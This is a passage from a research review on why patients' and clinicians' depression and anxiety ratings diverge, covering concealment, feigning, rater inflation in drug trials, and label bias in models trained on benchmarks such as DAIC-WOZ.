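Studies of people who died by suicide differ widely on how many had denied suicidal thoughts. Roske and colleagues cite studies in which half had denied them in the month before death and two-thirds had denied them when last asked. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* cites another in which only 8% had denied them when a physician asked. The studies may have counted different people, since someone no physician asked can't have denied anything. In that paper's own data on Dutch adults, 48% of those with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. Those who had told nobody tended to have fewer social contacts than those who had spoken, but also less frequent suicidal thoughts and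 less severe distress, so people who keep silent are not necessarily the most ill.

In the surveys and interviews, patients gave fairly consistent reasons for hiding information. In the two online surveys, about seven in ten respondents who had hidden suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault said they were embarrassed, and 66% in one survey and 53% in the other did not want to be judged or lectured. In *Non-disclosing youth*, the most common reason, given by 25.9% of the young respondents, was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential.

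Roske and colleagues analyzed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists or doctors to find the reasons people give when no researcher is asking. Of these videos, 90 gave a motive. In 31 of the 90, the creators expected to be punished for being honest, and 17 specifically wanted to avoid hospital. In another 28, they were managing other people's feelings or impressions, and nine of these described pretended improvement that passed for progress in therapy. Because the videos were chosen for their popularity, these counts can't show how common each motive is among patients. But pretended improvement is a serious problem for anyone who uses questionnaires to track treatment, because a falling score is the expected result of treatment.

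The effect of work on patients' self-ratings is harder to quantify. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* said that military clients feared the judgment of other service members and the consequences of reporting suicidal thoughts. Citrome's other case, a well-groomed and articulate woman, had learned to hide her depression from her coworkers and children, but it showed in her PHQ-9 score of 20. The working professionals in Ma, Kang and colleagues' study, who rated their symptoms as more severe than clinicians did, may include people who hide them in the same way.

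Concealing suicidal thoughts barely changes a patient's PHQ-9 total, since the item on them is worth at most 3 of 27 points. It may leave a zero on that item beside high scores for hopelessness and worthlessness, but many honest patients answer this way too. If the patient also denies the thoughts in the interview, both ratings are zero, and software that checks only whether the two agree will find no problem. Citrome believes that patients often mark zero because they fear being hospitalized, so he tells them that morbid thoughts are common before he asks.

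### Exaggerating for some gain

Feigning should make a patient's own rating higher than the clinician's, but only if the clinician detects it. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes a study that sent six actors simulating post-traumatic stress disorder to a treatment facility. The clinicians noticed nothing. After the researchers told them that some patients were simulators, they identified half of the actors and wrongly accused 57% of the genuine patients of feigning. A clinician who believes a feigning patient will also give a high rating, and one who becomes suspicious may rate an honest patient's symptoms lower than the patient does.

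The rate of feigning depends on what the person stands to gain. *Detecting Malingered COVID-19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026) cites rates from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic ones, while the paper that describes the actors cites 10–30% for psychiatric outpatients. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of 9,794 people whom an insurer, employer or other third party had sent for assessment. Between 17% and 67% of them exaggerated.

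None of the 46 groups in that review consisted of people assessed for depression or anxiety. Two-thirds had brain injuries, and a quarter had chronic pain. Darzi and colleagues also note that studies define exaggeration inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell deliberate deception from distress that makes symptoms feel worse. Their conclusion that almost half of women and a third of men may exaggerate is weaker still. It comes from comparing the rate of exaggeration in studies with more women (47%) to the rate in studies with fewer (31%), and a difference between studies can't show that the women in them were the ones who exaggerated. They rate that evidence as low in certainty.

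Surveys of the public give higher figures than the clinical samples, but they ask whether people have ever feigned symptoms. In Puente-López, Pina and colleagues' *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* (2022), a third of 1,003 participants said they had. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were among the most commonly feigned, along with headache and neck pain. The COVID-19 paper reports that the most common motive across such research is sick leave (36.3%), followed by social security benefits (20.6%) and insurance claims (15%). Many of the people who admit to feigning will have done so only once, with a minor complaint such as a headache, to get a day off.

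There is less evidence on whether patients exaggerate to get treatment. Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues asked hospital patients which practical benefits they expected clinicians to help them get, and 73 of the 168 named at least one. The most common was help with work, and twelve patients wanted reimbursement for exceptional medical costs such as plastic surgery. Expecting such help is not evidence of exaggeration, and many of these patients will have needed it.

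### How validity checks work

Most checks for over-reporting ask about symptoms that real patients seldom have. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) has 75 yes-or-no questions about rare, atypical or extreme symptoms. Each "yes" that a genuine patient would be unlikely to give adds to the score, and a score above the cut-off suggests over-reporting. The MMPI-2-RF, a long personality inventory, has a similar scale of 16 bodily complaints that hospital patients rarely report. Other tests measure effort with memory or attention tasks so easy that even impaired people pass them.

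The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have no items designed to detect exaggeration. They ask only about common symptoms, so anyone who wants a high score can report all of them.

*Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* tested the SIMS on people told to feign and on people assessors already suspected of feigning. The figures for hospital and neurological patients come from Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues, who cite an earlier study for the neurological patients.

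| Group | Cut-off | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People instructed to feign | 14 or more | 100% |
| Their honest controls | 14 or more | 17% |
| Suspected malingerers in a forensic sample | 14 or more | 77% |
| Psychiatric patients diagnosed before imprisonment | 14 or more | 51% |
| Hospital patients referred for psychological assessment | Above 16 | 26% |
| Neurological patients | Above 16 | 12% |

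The SIMS appears to work very well on people instructed to feign, but poorly in the forensic settings where it is used. If 20% of a forensic group were feigning, the forensic figures above imply that only 27% of the people it flags would be feigning, as would 10% of those it does not flag. These estimates assume that the assessors' original suspicions were right.

Severe illness seems to be one reason for the false alarms. In the hospital sample, SIMS scores correlated 0.61 with general psychological distress, so a high score may partly reflect how ill someone feels. Over-reporting can also be honest. SIMS scores correlated 0.44 with alexithymia (trouble identifying feelings), and still 0.35 among the 84 patients who expected no practical gain. Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that people who can't identify their bodily sensations may report symptoms inaccurately without meaning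 to.

The alexithymia scale is itself a questionnaire, and a patient who agrees with everything will score high on both it and the SIMS. The researchers argue that this does not explain the link, because SIMS scores correlated 0.46 with difficulty identifying feelings and only 0.18 with a preference for thinking about external matters, whereas indiscriminate over-reporting should raise scores on both subscales. However, the second subscale had a reliability of only 0.45, which would weaken its correlation with anything, so over-reporting could still explain the link.

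Checks of this kind miss patients who exaggerate only ordinary symptoms. They also miss concealment, because a patient who denies everything gets the best possible SIMS score. Knowing that a patient is antisocial can't replace a check, since the share of antisocial patients who over-reported ranged from 11% to 90% in the studies collected in *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*.

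### What people do when told to feign

A small dataset by the psychologists Irena Boskovic and Luciano Giromini suggests that feigners don't report every symptom on an ordinary symptom scale, though someone designing a check for such a scale might expect them to. It covers university students who completed the PCL-5, a questionnaire with 20 post-traumatic symptoms rated from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Of these students, 69 had been injured, and 46 had not and answered honestly. Another 39 had not been injured, but the researchers told them that reporting an injury would earn them a tuition deduction they weren't entitled to, and that nobody would find out.

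*The Average Patient* (2026) reanalyzed these answers by comparing people with the same total score, to separate which symptoms they reported from how high they scored. The feigners left some symptoms out, much as real patients do. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03), while honest uninjured students did so 0.99 times as often (0.91 to 1.09). The feigners' totals were also no higher than the injured students'.

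The analysis also trained a classifier to tell feigners from injured students by their item scores, and it did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51. This is a weak test, because only 14 to 24 injured students were available for each comparison. A small difference in "not at all" answers may exist too, since the feigners' odds of giving that answer were 0.71 times those of the injured students. (Language models that play patients use "not at all" far less often, and the section on testing software returns to them.)

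The study was small and used a post-traumatic scale, and students who imagine an injury may not behave like people who claim depression to get a pension. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a plausible mixture of symptoms is honestly reported. The pattern of ordinary symptoms did not reliably identify feigners in this study, whereas questions about bizarre symptoms identified every instructed feigner in the forensic study.

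### Whether people tell a computer more

Patients who keep quiet out of embarrassment might be franker with a machine, and some research supports this. The review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* summarizes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell the clinician, and the computer interview predicted suicidality better than the clinician's did. The Decision Lab's *Why do human-like AI chats make us overshare and obey?* describes an experiment with a virtual interviewer that people secretly controlled. Participants who believed it was automated were more willing to talk about their mental health symptoms. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports the same pattern in earlier work and attributes it to the impression that virtual agents are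 less judgmental.

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against the idea that people disclose more to a chatbot. In the study, 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The wording was the same for everyone, but the question came from a doctor in the room, a doctor on a screen or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on a screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in the room and the chatbot is moderately large (0.59 standard deviations). People did not feel less inhibited with the chatbot.

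The experiment measured what people thought they would do, and no participant had a real symptom to reveal or a real doctor to face. Participants who saw the doctor on a screen also mostly agreed that they had chatted with a machine, averaging 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for the chatbot group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about preferring a face-to-face doctor than about differences between human and artificial partners on a screen.

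Two further studies found that people open up more when they think they are talking to a person. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants revealed more personal information to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human.

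These results may be less contradictory than they seem, because they measure different things. Emotional closeness and personal stories benefit from a partner who seems to care, while admitting to a shameful symptom may be easier when nobody is there to judge. Comfort is a weaker measure than either. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human, but only six in the second survey, and none in the first, were more comfortable with the AI.

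Whether a computer helps patients disclose more probably depends on why they conceal their symptoms. It can reduce embarrassment, but it can't remove the fear of hospital if the answers go to a clinician who can arrange an admission. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most already had professional care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. The more serious a participant's condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. If patients know that software will pass on their answers, those with the most severe symptoms may therefore be the least willing to disclose them.

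## What distorts a clinician's rating

When a patient and a clinician disagree, the clinician may be wrong. Clinicians draw the line between mild and severe in different places, ask different questions, and sometimes have a reason to prefer one score over another. Psychiatrists learned how large such differences could be by comparing diagnoses in the United States and Britain.

### The same patients, different diagnoses

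*Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* cites hospital figures from 1961. First admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales, while those for manic-depressive psychosis were about nine times as common in England and Wales. Either the illnesses occurred at different rates in the two populations, or doctors used the diagnoses differently.

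*Cross-National Study of Diagnosis of the Mental Disorders* compared patients in a New York and a London mental hospital. Patients with similar symptoms mostly got similar diagnoses. The exception was patients with marked mood disturbance and little disorganized thinking, whom the New York staff tended to diagnose with schizophrenia and the London staff with a mood disorder.

That study still compared different patients, but in 1971 researchers showed the same videotaped interviews, with three American and five English patients, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two audiences disagreed badly about some of the eight patients. The American idea of schizophrenia was much broader and included part of what British psychiatrists called depression, and some of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

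Agreement had been poor within the United States too. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, studies from 1949 onward found that two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than chance. Lin (2026) recounts in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* that psychiatry responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews. Criteria list the symptoms a diagnosis requires, and a structured interview makes clinicians ask about each one.

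This solved only part of the problem. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Agreement was 0.48 on a measure interpreted like kappa, which means two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly better. All the doctors read the same text, so differences in interviewing can't explain their disagreement.

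The overall figure makes agreement on depression look worse than it was. In the depression case, 88% of the doctors chose the diagnosis the researchers intended, compared with 37% to 54% in the three schizophrenia cases. But these were written cases, in which the symptoms had already been identified. Boberg and colleagues also list results from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians interviewed real patients and kappa was 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety.

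### How closely trained raters agree

Rating severity takes less judgment than making a diagnosis, but the rater still has to choose a number for each item. On the HAM-D, a patient who says "I suppose I've been a bit low" after some prompting could get a 1 from one rater and a 2 from another. A rater who regularly picks the higher number has an offset that can add up to several points over the scale's 17 items.

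Researchers usually limit this with training. Vail and colleagues trained their raters to an ICC of at least 0.8 on the Hamilton scales before collecting data, and the raters of the 15 taped MADRS interviews reached 0.88. Both figures are good by the usual standards, but raters can still disagree widely about a single patient. If scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 8 points, an ICC of 0.80 implies a standard error of measurement of about 3.6 points.

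Sachs, DeBonis and colleagues (2015), in *Is a computer simulated rater good enough*, report much the same thing from drug trials. When raters score the same video to qualify for a trial, their HAM-D totals commonly have a standard deviation above 3.5. At 3.5, two raters picked at random could ordinarily differ by almost 10 points on the same patient. In the trial Sachs and colleagues studied, raters qualified if their total was within 5 points of the experts' score and no more than two items were off by more than a point, so two qualified raters could be 10 points apart.

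Raters probably agree less in practice, when they do their own interviews, as the wide limits of agreement between two MADRS interviews of the same patient suggest.

A rater's standards can also change over time. Vail and colleagues call this rater drift and attribute it to habituation or fatigue. They held weekly calibration sessions to prevent it, but did not measure how much drift there would have been without them. If a rater gradually comes to score the same symptoms two points lower over three months, a patient whose symptoms haven't changed will seem to have improved by two points. A trial with a control group can subtract this false improvement, but a clinic that tracks only its own patients can't. One way to detect drift is to have raters rescore an old recording without telling them they have seen it before.

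### The interview itself

Fodor and colleagues point out that the original MADRS gives no guidance on how to question a patient. Later researchers wrote a guide with set questions and follow-ups for each item. Without such a guide, a rater may skip a topic or lead the patient. If a rater never asks about guilt and enters a 0, the score looks the same as if the patient had denied feeling guilty. A leading question such as "You're sleeping better now, aren't you?" encourages agreement from a patient who doesn't want to disappoint the doctor.

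Even with a script, clinicians can interview poorly. An expert who listened to 104 recorded HAM-D interviews from two drug trials judged them brief, cursory and below the standard such trials should expect. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) cites an analysis of recordings from a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine. The drug's advantage over placebo was much larger when interviewers kept to the format, asked the same questions and took enough time.

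Some raters form one overall impression and score every item to match it, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater who decides early on that a patient is moderately depressed may give a 2 for a vague answer about guilt that would otherwise get a 1. This makes the item scores correlate more strongly, so high internal consistency does not prove that the rating was careful. A reviewer can check for this by scoring single items from a recording without hearing the rest.

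A patient's manner can create that impression. A rater who went by appearance would have underrated Citrome's well-groomed patient. A talkative patient may seem more energetic than he feels and use up so much of the half hour that the rater rushes the last items. It is unclear how often either happens.

Mood seems harder to agree on than sleep. In *Psychometric data monitoring in clinical trials*, Yavorsky, Engelhardt and colleagues compared clinicians' MADRS ratings with a HAM-D that patients completed by automated telephone. At the first visit, clinicians' ratings of reported sadness correlated only 0.06 with patients' answers about depressed mood, whereas the sleep and appetite items agreed moderately or strongly. By the fourth visit, the correlation for mood was 0.52. The early figure exaggerates the disagreement, because patients' scores cover a narrow range at entry, which lowers the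 correlation.

Raters' expectations can also distort their ratings. *Factors Contributing to Failed Trials of New Agents* (Greist, Mundt and Kobak, 2002) describes how a clinician in a masked drug trial may notice side effects, guess that the patient is taking the real drug and interpret ambiguous answers as improvement. In psychotherapy trials, the measured effect of masking was small and uncertain.

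### How a trial inflates its starting scores

Most antidepressant trials admit only patients who reach a minimum score. Suppose the minimum is 20 on the HAM-D and a careful outside rater would give a patient 18. The clinic's rater hesitates between 1 and 2 on two items, chooses 2 both times, and the patient enters the trial with a score of 20. After that, the rater has no reason to round up. Eight weeks later, the patient has recovered a little and scores 14. The trial records an improvement of six points, but two of those points come from the inflated first score.

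Raters can do this without being dishonest. Sponsors usually pay clinics for each patient they enroll, and Greist and colleagues add that clinics compete to recruit quickly. They also mention compassion, because a trial may be a suffering patient's only way to get treatment. Some raters may go further and coach patients on how to answer. *When Placebo Response Isn't Placebo Response* (Clinical Research News, 2014) presents this as a risk that computerized interviews avoid.

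False improvement alone would cancel out because it affects the drug and placebo groups equally. Inflated scores do more harm by admitting people with mild depression, who often improve on placebo and so leave the drug less room to show a benefit. Inflated scores may be one reason trials of effective drugs often fail. Psychiatric Times' *NCDEU II New Research Methodology Leads Issues* describes a review of 37 antidepressant trials, 13 of which showed no benefit on any of four measures.

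### Evidence from second ratings

The most direct test is to have someone outside the clinic rate the same patients. *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter et al., 2010) did this in a two-center trial that required a HAM-D score above 17 from the clinic's own rater for entry. At each of three visits, a clinic rater and a remote rater on a video link interviewed the patient separately, without seeing each other's scores. The remote raters scored 35% of the admitted patients below 17. Patients on placebo improved by 7.52 points according to the clinic raters and by 3.18 according to the remote raters.

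Kobak worked for MedAvante, a company that sold remote ratings. The result is also less damning than it looks, because honest raters would produce part of it. Near the threshold, a patient is admitted if the clinic's rating errs upward and excluded if it errs downward, so the admitted patients' scores are too high on average. If the threshold is the applicants' average score and two honest raters' scores correlate at 0.80, the second rater will score about 20% of the admitted patients below the threshold. If the correlation is 0.60, the share is about 30%.

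Honest errors would also explain why the clinic and remote raters no longer differed significantly at the end of the trial. But they don't easily explain why the clinic raters still scored patients higher a week after the baseline visit, when patients no longer had to qualify for the trial. Nudging, or raters' reluctance to contradict a score they had just given, is a likelier reason.

A trial in generalized anxiety disorder gave similar results. Patients needed a HAM-A score of at least 20 to enter, and the clinics' raters gave the 122 placebo patients an average of 24.0. Remote raters, who didn't know the entry rules, gave them an average of 19.8 and scored 52% of them below 20. By the end of the trial, the two averages were close, at 14.6 and 14.0.

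Computers have produced similar figures. In a HAM-A trial that Greist and colleagues describe, clinicians had scored every patient at 20 or more, but an automated telephone version scored 52.4% of them below 20. Greist and his co-authors worked for a company that developed such systems, and the telephone version records only what patients say about themselves. Still, its low scores predicted dropout. Of the patients it scored between 6 and 15, 46% dropped out, compared with 16% of those whom both methods scored at 20 or more.

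Computerized ratings are not perfectly reliable either. In *Computerized assessment of depression and anxiety over the telephone* (1999), the telephone HAM-A had a test-retest reliability of 0.97, but the telephone HAM-D's was only 0.74.

*Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies* (Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,034 starting scores from 20 trials, 14 of which used the MADRS to decide who got in and six the HAM-D. After adjustment for how strict the thresholds were, MADRS scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry. Kott and colleagues attribute this to inflation, but patients who qualify on one scale will, on average, look a little less ill on another even if nobody inflates scores. If the two scales correlate 0.88, applicants' MADRS scores have a standard deviation of 8 and the admitted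 patients are one standard deviation above the average applicant, this alone would account for about one point. That would leave one or two points to be explained by raters nudging scores upward.

Not every comparison shows inflation. In Sachs and colleagues' trial, clinic raters and a computer program that imitates a rater both interviewed patients with a 24-item HAM-D. At screening, the clinics' scores averaged 29.5 and the computer's 29.9. But from week 9 on, the computer's averages were 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than the clinics'. If the computer normally scores that much higher, then relative to the computer, the clinic raters were scoring one to two points higher at entry than they did later. Patients' growing familiarity with the program could also explain the shift.

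Agreement between the clinic and computer scores also improved after entry, with the ICC rising from 0.58 at screening to 0.85 at week 9. Most of the rise came from the wider spread of scores at week 9, as it did in the comparisons of patients' and clinicians' ratings. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of the difference between the clinic and computer scores fell only from about 6.2 points to 5.5.

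Based on these comparisons, clinicians' ratings are probably inflated by a point or two on average, and by more in some trials. The shares of patients "wrongly" admitted, such as 35% and 52%, overstate this inflation.

### Which patients clinicians misjudge

It is hard to show that clinicians misjudge a particular group of patients, because those patients may also describe themselves differently. The 1971 study avoided this problem by having both audiences rate the same patients. It found a cultural difference between psychiatrists who shared a language, but it did not measure how well either audience understood patients from elsewhere.

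A rater who works through an interpreter, or with a patient speaking a second language, could easily mistake pauses to find words for slowed speech. Few studies have measured such errors directly. In the 91 psychotherapy trials discussed earlier, whether the trial took place in a Western country only weakly predicted the difference between clinicians' and patients' results (an importance of 0.19, against 0.28 for masking). But that analysis would miss an error that shifted the ratings of both groups in a trial equally.

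*Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* treats older people's lower self-ratings as under-reporting. But the observers' ratings could equally be too high, for instance if observers mistake poor sleep or tiredness from physical illness for symptoms of depression. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds in long-lasting depression. The inpatient study that found no effect of sex on the relation between BDI and HAM-D scores had only 216 patients, so it could have missed a modest bias.

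### Incentives outside trials

Thresholds also matter in ordinary care. Some insurers pay for magnetic stimulation of the brain only if a standard scale shows severe depression. A clinician who thinks a patient needs the treatment but scores them two points short is in much the same position as the trial rater with a borderline applicant. The motives Greist and colleagues describe, especially sympathy, apply at least as strongly when the clinician has known the patient for years.

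Incentives can also lower ratings. A service that has to show good results benefits from low scores at discharge, and Greist and colleagues note that clinicians may rate patients as improved because they want them to be. A high score at the start and a low one at the end make the treatment look more effective than it was.

It is reasonable to expect inflation near these thresholds, but the trial evidence can't show how large it is. Clinics seldom collect a second rating to compare with the first. A developer who uses clinic records should at least find out whether anything depended on the score.

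### What the checks cost

No single check catches every error.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters score the same video | Offsets, and drift if repeated | Questions that raters skip in their own interviews | Raters' time |
| Reviewers re-score recordings | Leading or skipped questions, misused anchors | Symptoms that nobody asked about | About 40 minutes per interview |
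| A remote clinician repeats the interview | Nudged scores, poor interviews | Errors that both clinicians make | A second interview at each visit |
| A computer asks the questions | Nudged scores | Whatever the patient hides or doesn't notice | About 12 minutes of the patient's time |
| Analysts count scores just above the threshold | Clinics that may be nudging | Which patients they nudged | Almost nothing |

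MedAvante-ProPhase (2018) used the last of these in a trial that admitted patients with a QIDS score of 11 or more. Its analysts calculated the percentage of each clinic's scores that fell from 11 to 13. A clinic with an unusually high share deserves a closer look, although it may see milder patients. The analysts then compared the clinics' scores with HAM-D ratings by independent clinicians who telephoned the patients.

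Re-scoring recordings takes far more work. In Fodor and colleagues' data, reviewers marked 60 of 610 interviews as problematic. The recordings came to about 407 hours, or nearly seven hours of listening for each problematic interview found. This explains the interest in software that could pick out the disputed interviews first.

Recording can also change the interview. One rater told Khan and colleagues that monitoring drew her attention away from the patient and toward the form and her own performance. Patients were reluctant to sign up for taped sessions, and several checked that the tape was off before they talked freely.

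Khan and colleagues suspect that such checks can keep a trial from showing that a drug works. At one research center, they compared two trials that used recorded, scripted and independently appraised MADRS interviews with two that used ordinary interviews. Patients on the drugs improved about equally, by 13.5 and 13.7 points. Patients on placebo improved by 11.5 points in the recorded trials and by 5.4 in the others, so only the trials with ordinary interviews showed that the drugs worked.

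This is weak evidence against recording. The recorded trials had only 22 placebo patients, and they required a MADRS score of at least 30, whereas the others required 26. A higher threshold gives raters more reason to inflate scores, which alone could have produced the larger fall on placebo. Khan and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, but if those scores were inflated, the adjustment can't remove the inflation. They also worked at the center whose raters the checks were monitoring, so, like Kobak, they had a stake in the result.

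Central rating failed to help in other trials. In one, remote raters both chose the patients and rated the outcome, and found no significant difference between placebo and escitalopram, an established antidepressant. In another, the clinics' own raters detected a benefit of a drug combination (p = 0.030) that the remote raters did not (p = 0.124). Those two p-values are not far apart, and neither trial shows which raters were right. Remote raters seem to reduce inflated ratings at entry, but whether they make drug effects easier to detect is unproven.

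A cheaper option, which Kott and colleagues mention as an earlier recommendation, is to use one scale to admit patients to a trial and a different one to measure the outcome. A rater may still inflate a score so that a patient qualifies, but that score is no longer the baseline for measuring improvement.

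## Choosing the score a model learns to predict

A model that estimates symptom severity from speech or text learns from ratings by patients or clinicians, and both make errors. If it is trained on PHQ-9 scores, it learns to predict those scores, including whatever makes them differ from patients' actual severity, and more data of the same kind won't fix this.

### How a model copies bias

Each person's label is a sum of three parts:

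label = severity + bias + random error

Bias is the part of the error related to something about the person or the situation, such as a habit of playing symptoms down. Random error is the rest, and it averages out to zero.

Most of these models learn by making the squared difference between prediction and label as small as possible. Suppose three people describe their week in the same words and have labels of 8, 10 and 15. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 11. If X stands for a person's language, and E[... | X] for the average among everyone who uses that language, the best possible prediction is

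E[label | X] = E[severity | X] + E[bias | X]

Random error in the labels averages zero whatever people say, so it doesn't push the model's predictions in a particular direction. It does make the pattern harder to learn, so the model needs more examples, and it limits the model's measured accuracy. If the label has a reliability of 0.85, even a model that knew everyone's true severity would correlate only about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with it. But a model trained on thousands of noisy labels can be more accurate than any one of them.

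The effect of bias depends on whether it is related to how people talk. If everybody rates themselves two points too high, every prediction is two points too high and the ranking of patients stays the same. If the bias varies between people but is unrelated to how they talk, the model can learn only its average. If it is related to how they talk, the model learns to reproduce it in its predictions.

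Two groups of patients could have the same true severity, equivalent to 12 points on the PHQ-9, but report it differently. Patients in the first group say things like "can't complain" and score 8, while those in the second describe every setback in detail and score 14. A well-trained model will predict 8 for the first group and 14 for the second. Testing it on new patients with the same kind of label won't reveal the problem, because reproducing the bias counts as accuracy. On that test, a model that correctly predicted 12 for everyone would appear to be off by four points in the first group and two in the second.

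Extra inputs can make a model's estimates of true severity worse when the questionnaire scores it learns from are biased. If older people rate their symptoms two points too low, a model given their age will learn to subtract two points from their predicted scores. Its predictions will match the questionnaire better but true severity less well. If the errors in the questionnaire scores were purely random, adding age could only help.

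Clinicians' labels have the same problem. Trial raters seem to inflate scores by a point or two when patients are trying to qualify. A transcript may show that it comes from a screening visit, for instance if the patient explains how they heard about the trial. A model could then learn to add a point or two to scores at screening but not at later visits, reproducing the false improvement.

Researchers call the general problem label bias. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes it as one way health care models can harm some groups more than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that badly measured health data can make algorithms "reproduce and even magnify existing errors".

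### DAIC-WOZ, the usual benchmark

The most widely used public collection is the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Its original release, DAIC-WOZ, contains 189 interviews in North American English between participants and Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A person in another room controlled Ellie, which is why the name includes "WOZ", for "Wizard of Oz" (*When Consistency Becomes Bias*, 2026). An extended release, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, some of which Ellie conducted without an operator.

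According to *SIGMA* (2026), the participants were American adults, some of them veterans, who answered online advertisements and flyers. The organizers did not select them by diagnosis. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) counts 66 people in E-DAIC who scored 10 or more and 122 who scored below 5.

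The depression label in DAIC-WOZ is a self-report, so a model trained on it can be said to estimate what someone would have put on the PHQ-8 that day. Many papers call this task depression detection, which overstates what the model does. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) more cautiously calls it screening.

That paper also excludes ten interviews with known faults, such as transcripts that don't line up with the audio. The collection's own yes-or-no depression flag is unreliable too. Lin found that it disagrees with a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10 for six of the 275 participants.

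A model can also score well on these interviews without learning much about the participants. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell et al., 2026) cites a finding that many DAIC-WOZ models get their accuracy from Ellie's scripted questions rather than the participants' answers. This is probably because the operator chose each question after hearing the previous answer, so a follow-up question can reveal what the participant said.

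*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) describes one of the most accurate models on this benchmark. A language model rated each transcript from 0 to 10 on 23 questions about symptoms, word choice and distorted thinking, and a linear regression turned the ratings into a PHQ-8 estimate. The estimates were off by 2.91 points on average for 46 new participants.

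Bias could enter Lee and colleagues' model through its questions about distorted thinking, which make up 10 of the 23. Ratings of one such habit, dwelling on negative details while ignoring positive ones, correlated 0.82 with the model's predictions. People with depression often think this way, so the predictions probably reflect some real severity. But in the study by Ma, Kang and colleagues, rigid, negative beliefs were also more common among patients who rated themselves worse than clinicians did. The regression gives people with such beliefs higher scores whether they are more depressed or only rate themselves more harshly, and PHQ-8 labels can't distinguish the two.

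### Clinicians' scores as labels

Fewer systems learn from clinicians' ratings. Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, trained a small German language model on MADRS interviews to predict nine of the ten items. They left out apparent sadness because raters judge it partly from face and posture. The predictions were off by 0.7 to 1.0 points per item on a scale from 0 to 6 and matched the label exactly 35% to 49% of the time.

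Only 65 of Weber and colleagues' 126 interviews came from real patients. The researchers generated the other 61 to cover scores that few patients had, and used both kinds for testing as well as training. The results are therefore weaker evidence of agreement with clinicians than they appear.

A system trained on MADRS or HAM-D scores can claim to estimate the score that raters similar to those who labeled its training data would give. If those raters scored high, so will the model. Whether a HAM-D score counts as depression also depends on the cutoff. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tests models on one HAM-D collection with three definitions of a case, a score of at least 8, 17 or 24. A patient who scores 18 is depressed under the first two but not the third. Some papers report results for both self-ratings and clinicians' ratings. *Explainable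 Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining* (2025) uses DAIC-WOZ, which has self-ratings, and a collection of 84 Thai psychiatric patients with HAM-D scores, so its two sets of results differ in who did the rating as well as in language.

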